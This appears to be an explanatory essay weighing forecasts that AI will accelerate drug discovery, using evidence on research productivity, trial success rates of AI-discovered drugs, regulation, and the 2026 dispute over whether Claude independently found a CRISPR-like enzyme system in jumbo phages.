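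Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, doubts on historical grounds that faster laboratory work will be enough. In 2012 he and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the growth of computer chips. Over part of the same period, chemists became able to make about 800 times as many molecules a year and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, but speeding up these early steps did not produce more drugs per dollar.

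### Disease models and mid-stage trials

Scannell puts much of the blame on poor disease models, the animals and cell cultures in which researchers test drugs before trying them on people. In a 2024 review of 367 treatments tested in animals, Ineichen and colleagues found that half went on to some kind of human study but only 5% won approval. The podcast hosts Dattani and Trefethen quote the biologist Claus Wilke as writing, "We still can’t predict much of anything in biology."

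With Jim Bosley, Scannell showed in 2016 that a slightly better model can be worth more than a vast number of extra candidates. Suppose that researchers test many molecules in a model and choose the one with the best result. If both the test results and the true benefits follow a bell curve, the expected benefit of the chosen molecule, in standard deviations above the average, is

correlation between the test and the benefit in patients × expected best test result

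The expected best result is about 3.24 for 1,000 molecules and 3.85 for 10,000. With a correlation of 0.4, testing 10,000 molecules instead of 1,000 raises the expected benefit from 1.30 to 1.54. Testing 1,000 molecules with a correlation of 0.5 gives an expected benefit of 1.62.

This argument counts against AI that only proposes more molecules, but it supports Amodei's view if AI can also improve the models. He expects that it will, and insists that he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and invents methods, not a tool for analysing data. Scannell could agree that such a system would be valuable and still doubt that it will exist soon.

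The weakness of the models shows up in Phase II, the mid-stage trials in which researchers first look seriously for a benefit in patients. Only 29% of drugs that enter Phase II go on to Phase III, the lowest rate of any stage. Better drug targets could raise that rate. Minikel and colleagues reported in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported the link between the target and the disease. *We've promised to cure all disease for decades*, an essay by a Regeneron insider, says the company's genetics centre has sequenced the protein-coding genes of nearly three million people and supplied more than forty new targets and drug programmes. The essay compares this with what Hassabis now promises from Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he founded. The author considers the centre a great success, but it has not brought the end of disease close.

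AI is also getting better at designing the drugs themselves. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that Claude had designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, with little human help. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, though the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets and that two outside laboratories tested the designs. These results support the claim that AI can design molecules that bind, but they don't address Lowe's objection, because a binder can attach perfectly to a protein that has little to do with the disease.

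### Recruitment and regulation

Even a good drug has to wait for patients. In 2024 Unger and colleagues estimated that only about 7% of American adults with cancer join a trial of a treatment. Many live far from a hospital that runs trials, or do not meet the entry conditions. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A common approximation for the number of patients that a trial needs in each group is

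n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's benefit in standard deviations. A weak drug with a benefit of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, but a strong one with a benefit of 0.8 needs only about 25.

That is a good reply about benefit, but testing safety still requires large numbers of patients. To be 95% sure that a side effect strikes fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case, however well the drug works. Strong effects can also take years to appear. A treatment that prevents Alzheimer's disease in healthy 60-year-olds may take a decade to show a benefit, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the disease.

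The official review is a small part of the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six months for priority cases. Regulators affect the timetable more through the trials they require. Amodei points out that regulators authorised the COVID-19 vaccines within about nine months and argues that two months would have been enough.

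Reform can speed up some trials. In 2020 the RECOVERY trial enrolled patients across Britain's hospitals with very little paperwork and tested several COVID-19 treatments at once. In about 100 days it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. But dexamethasone was an old drug with well-known side effects, and the researchers needed to follow patients for only 28 days.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

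*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) compiles results up to the end of 2023. The table compares these results with the industry group's figures.

| Stage | All drugs, 2011–2020 | AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I (mainly safety) | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Phase II (first signs of benefit) | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Phase III (large trials) | 58% | No results yet |
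| Regulatory review | 91% | No results yet |

Chance does not easily explain the high Phase I rate. AI may be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, although small companies with only one or two drugs also have a strong reason to call a trial successful and continue. The Phase II rate is more relevant to Lowe's objection, but four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, which includes the usual 29%. If both rates held and later stages were no better than usual, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs would win approval, which is more than double the present rate but still means that most would fail.

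Results since then have been mixed. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a Phase II trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company had used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, 18 of whom took that dose. In the same year Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its leading drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain because early signs of benefit did not last.

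The drug closest to approval may be zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that succeeded in two Phase III trials in late 2025. Its inventors relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it AI-designed. No drug that AI designed from the start appears to have won approval yet, but AI has found a new use for an old drug. In February 2020, BenevolentAI used its software to suggest baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for COVID-19, and US regulators fully approved that use in 2022. Doctors already knew a good deal about the drug's safety, so the developers could skip much of the usual work.

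Isomorphic has yet to report any results in patients. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have its first drugs in trials by the end of that year, and a year later he expected trials to begin by the end of 2026. His optimism resembles that of investigators about their own clinical trials. In August 2026, according to *Cure all disease* (2026), Hassabis announced that he would give the company more of his time. Anthropic began searching for drugs against neglected diseases in 2026, but when R&D World reported on it, the company had not said what it would do with promising candidates once they were ready for human trials.

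### The dispute over Claude and the jumbo phage enzymes

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for closer study. One copy of Claude found a series of short, repeated DNA sequences beside such a gene in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR. Amodei told the UN Security Council that it might be a new mechanism for editing genes, but called the finding preliminary. Anthropic said the search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

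Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He first found the enzymes in 2022 in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages, and a 2023 patent filing names him as a co-inventor. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had also shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

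Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described part of the system: one of the enzymes and the stretch of DNA next to it. Anthropic claims to have recognised the repeats and connected them with the enzyme and a neighbouring gene. Mestre says his group did this more than a year earlier.

In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre acknowledged that he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the company's scientists guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic has not published the exact prompts, which would help settle the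 matter.

If Claude found the pattern without hints, it did in a day what very few specialists had already done. That would be good evidence for Amodei's view that there are important discoveries left to make for someone clever or tireless enough to notice them. The evidence is much weaker if hints guided Claude.

In either case, Claude sped up only the search. Nobody has shown what the enzymes do or that they can edit genes, and human scientists did all the laboratory experiments. Scripps News also quotes Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, who thinks robots are not close to doing the fiddly work that a good student does almost by instinct. Others are more hopeful. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes an OpenAI model that designed experiments for a robotic laboratory and revised them based on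 the results. Robots probably matter more to laboratory work than better advice from AI, since AI gave beginners no clear help in the 2025 laboratory trial.

### Results that would favour each side

Several results over the next decade should help show which step limits progress. The thresholds in the table are rough, but anyone could check whether they have been met.

| By the end of | Would favour Amodei and Hassabis | Would favour their critics |
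|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Researchers show what Claude's enzymes do and use them to edit human cells | Their function is still unknown |
| 2030 | At least 45% of AI-designed drugs succeed in Phase II | About 30% succeed |
| 2032 | Several new AI-designed drugs go from first human dose to approval within five years | They still take about ten |
| 2035 | Cancer death rates are less than half of today's | They are about 17% lower, as the present trend implies |

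The Phase II result would be the most informative because it directly tests Lowe's and Scannell's main objection. About 100 completed trials would be enough to distinguish a 45% success rate from the usual 29%. If the rate rises but approval still takes ten years, AI will have produced better drugs, and Cowen will have been right that institutions now determine the pace. If the rate stays near 29% while the number of candidates rises sharply, the main limit is probably still that researchers don't know which targets matter in people.

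Hassabis's decade ends in about 2035, but Amodei's deadline depends on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei could make his forecast much easier to judge by announcing when he thinks it has arrived. Otherwise, if most diseases are still common in 2036, his supporters could say that his ten years have not started.
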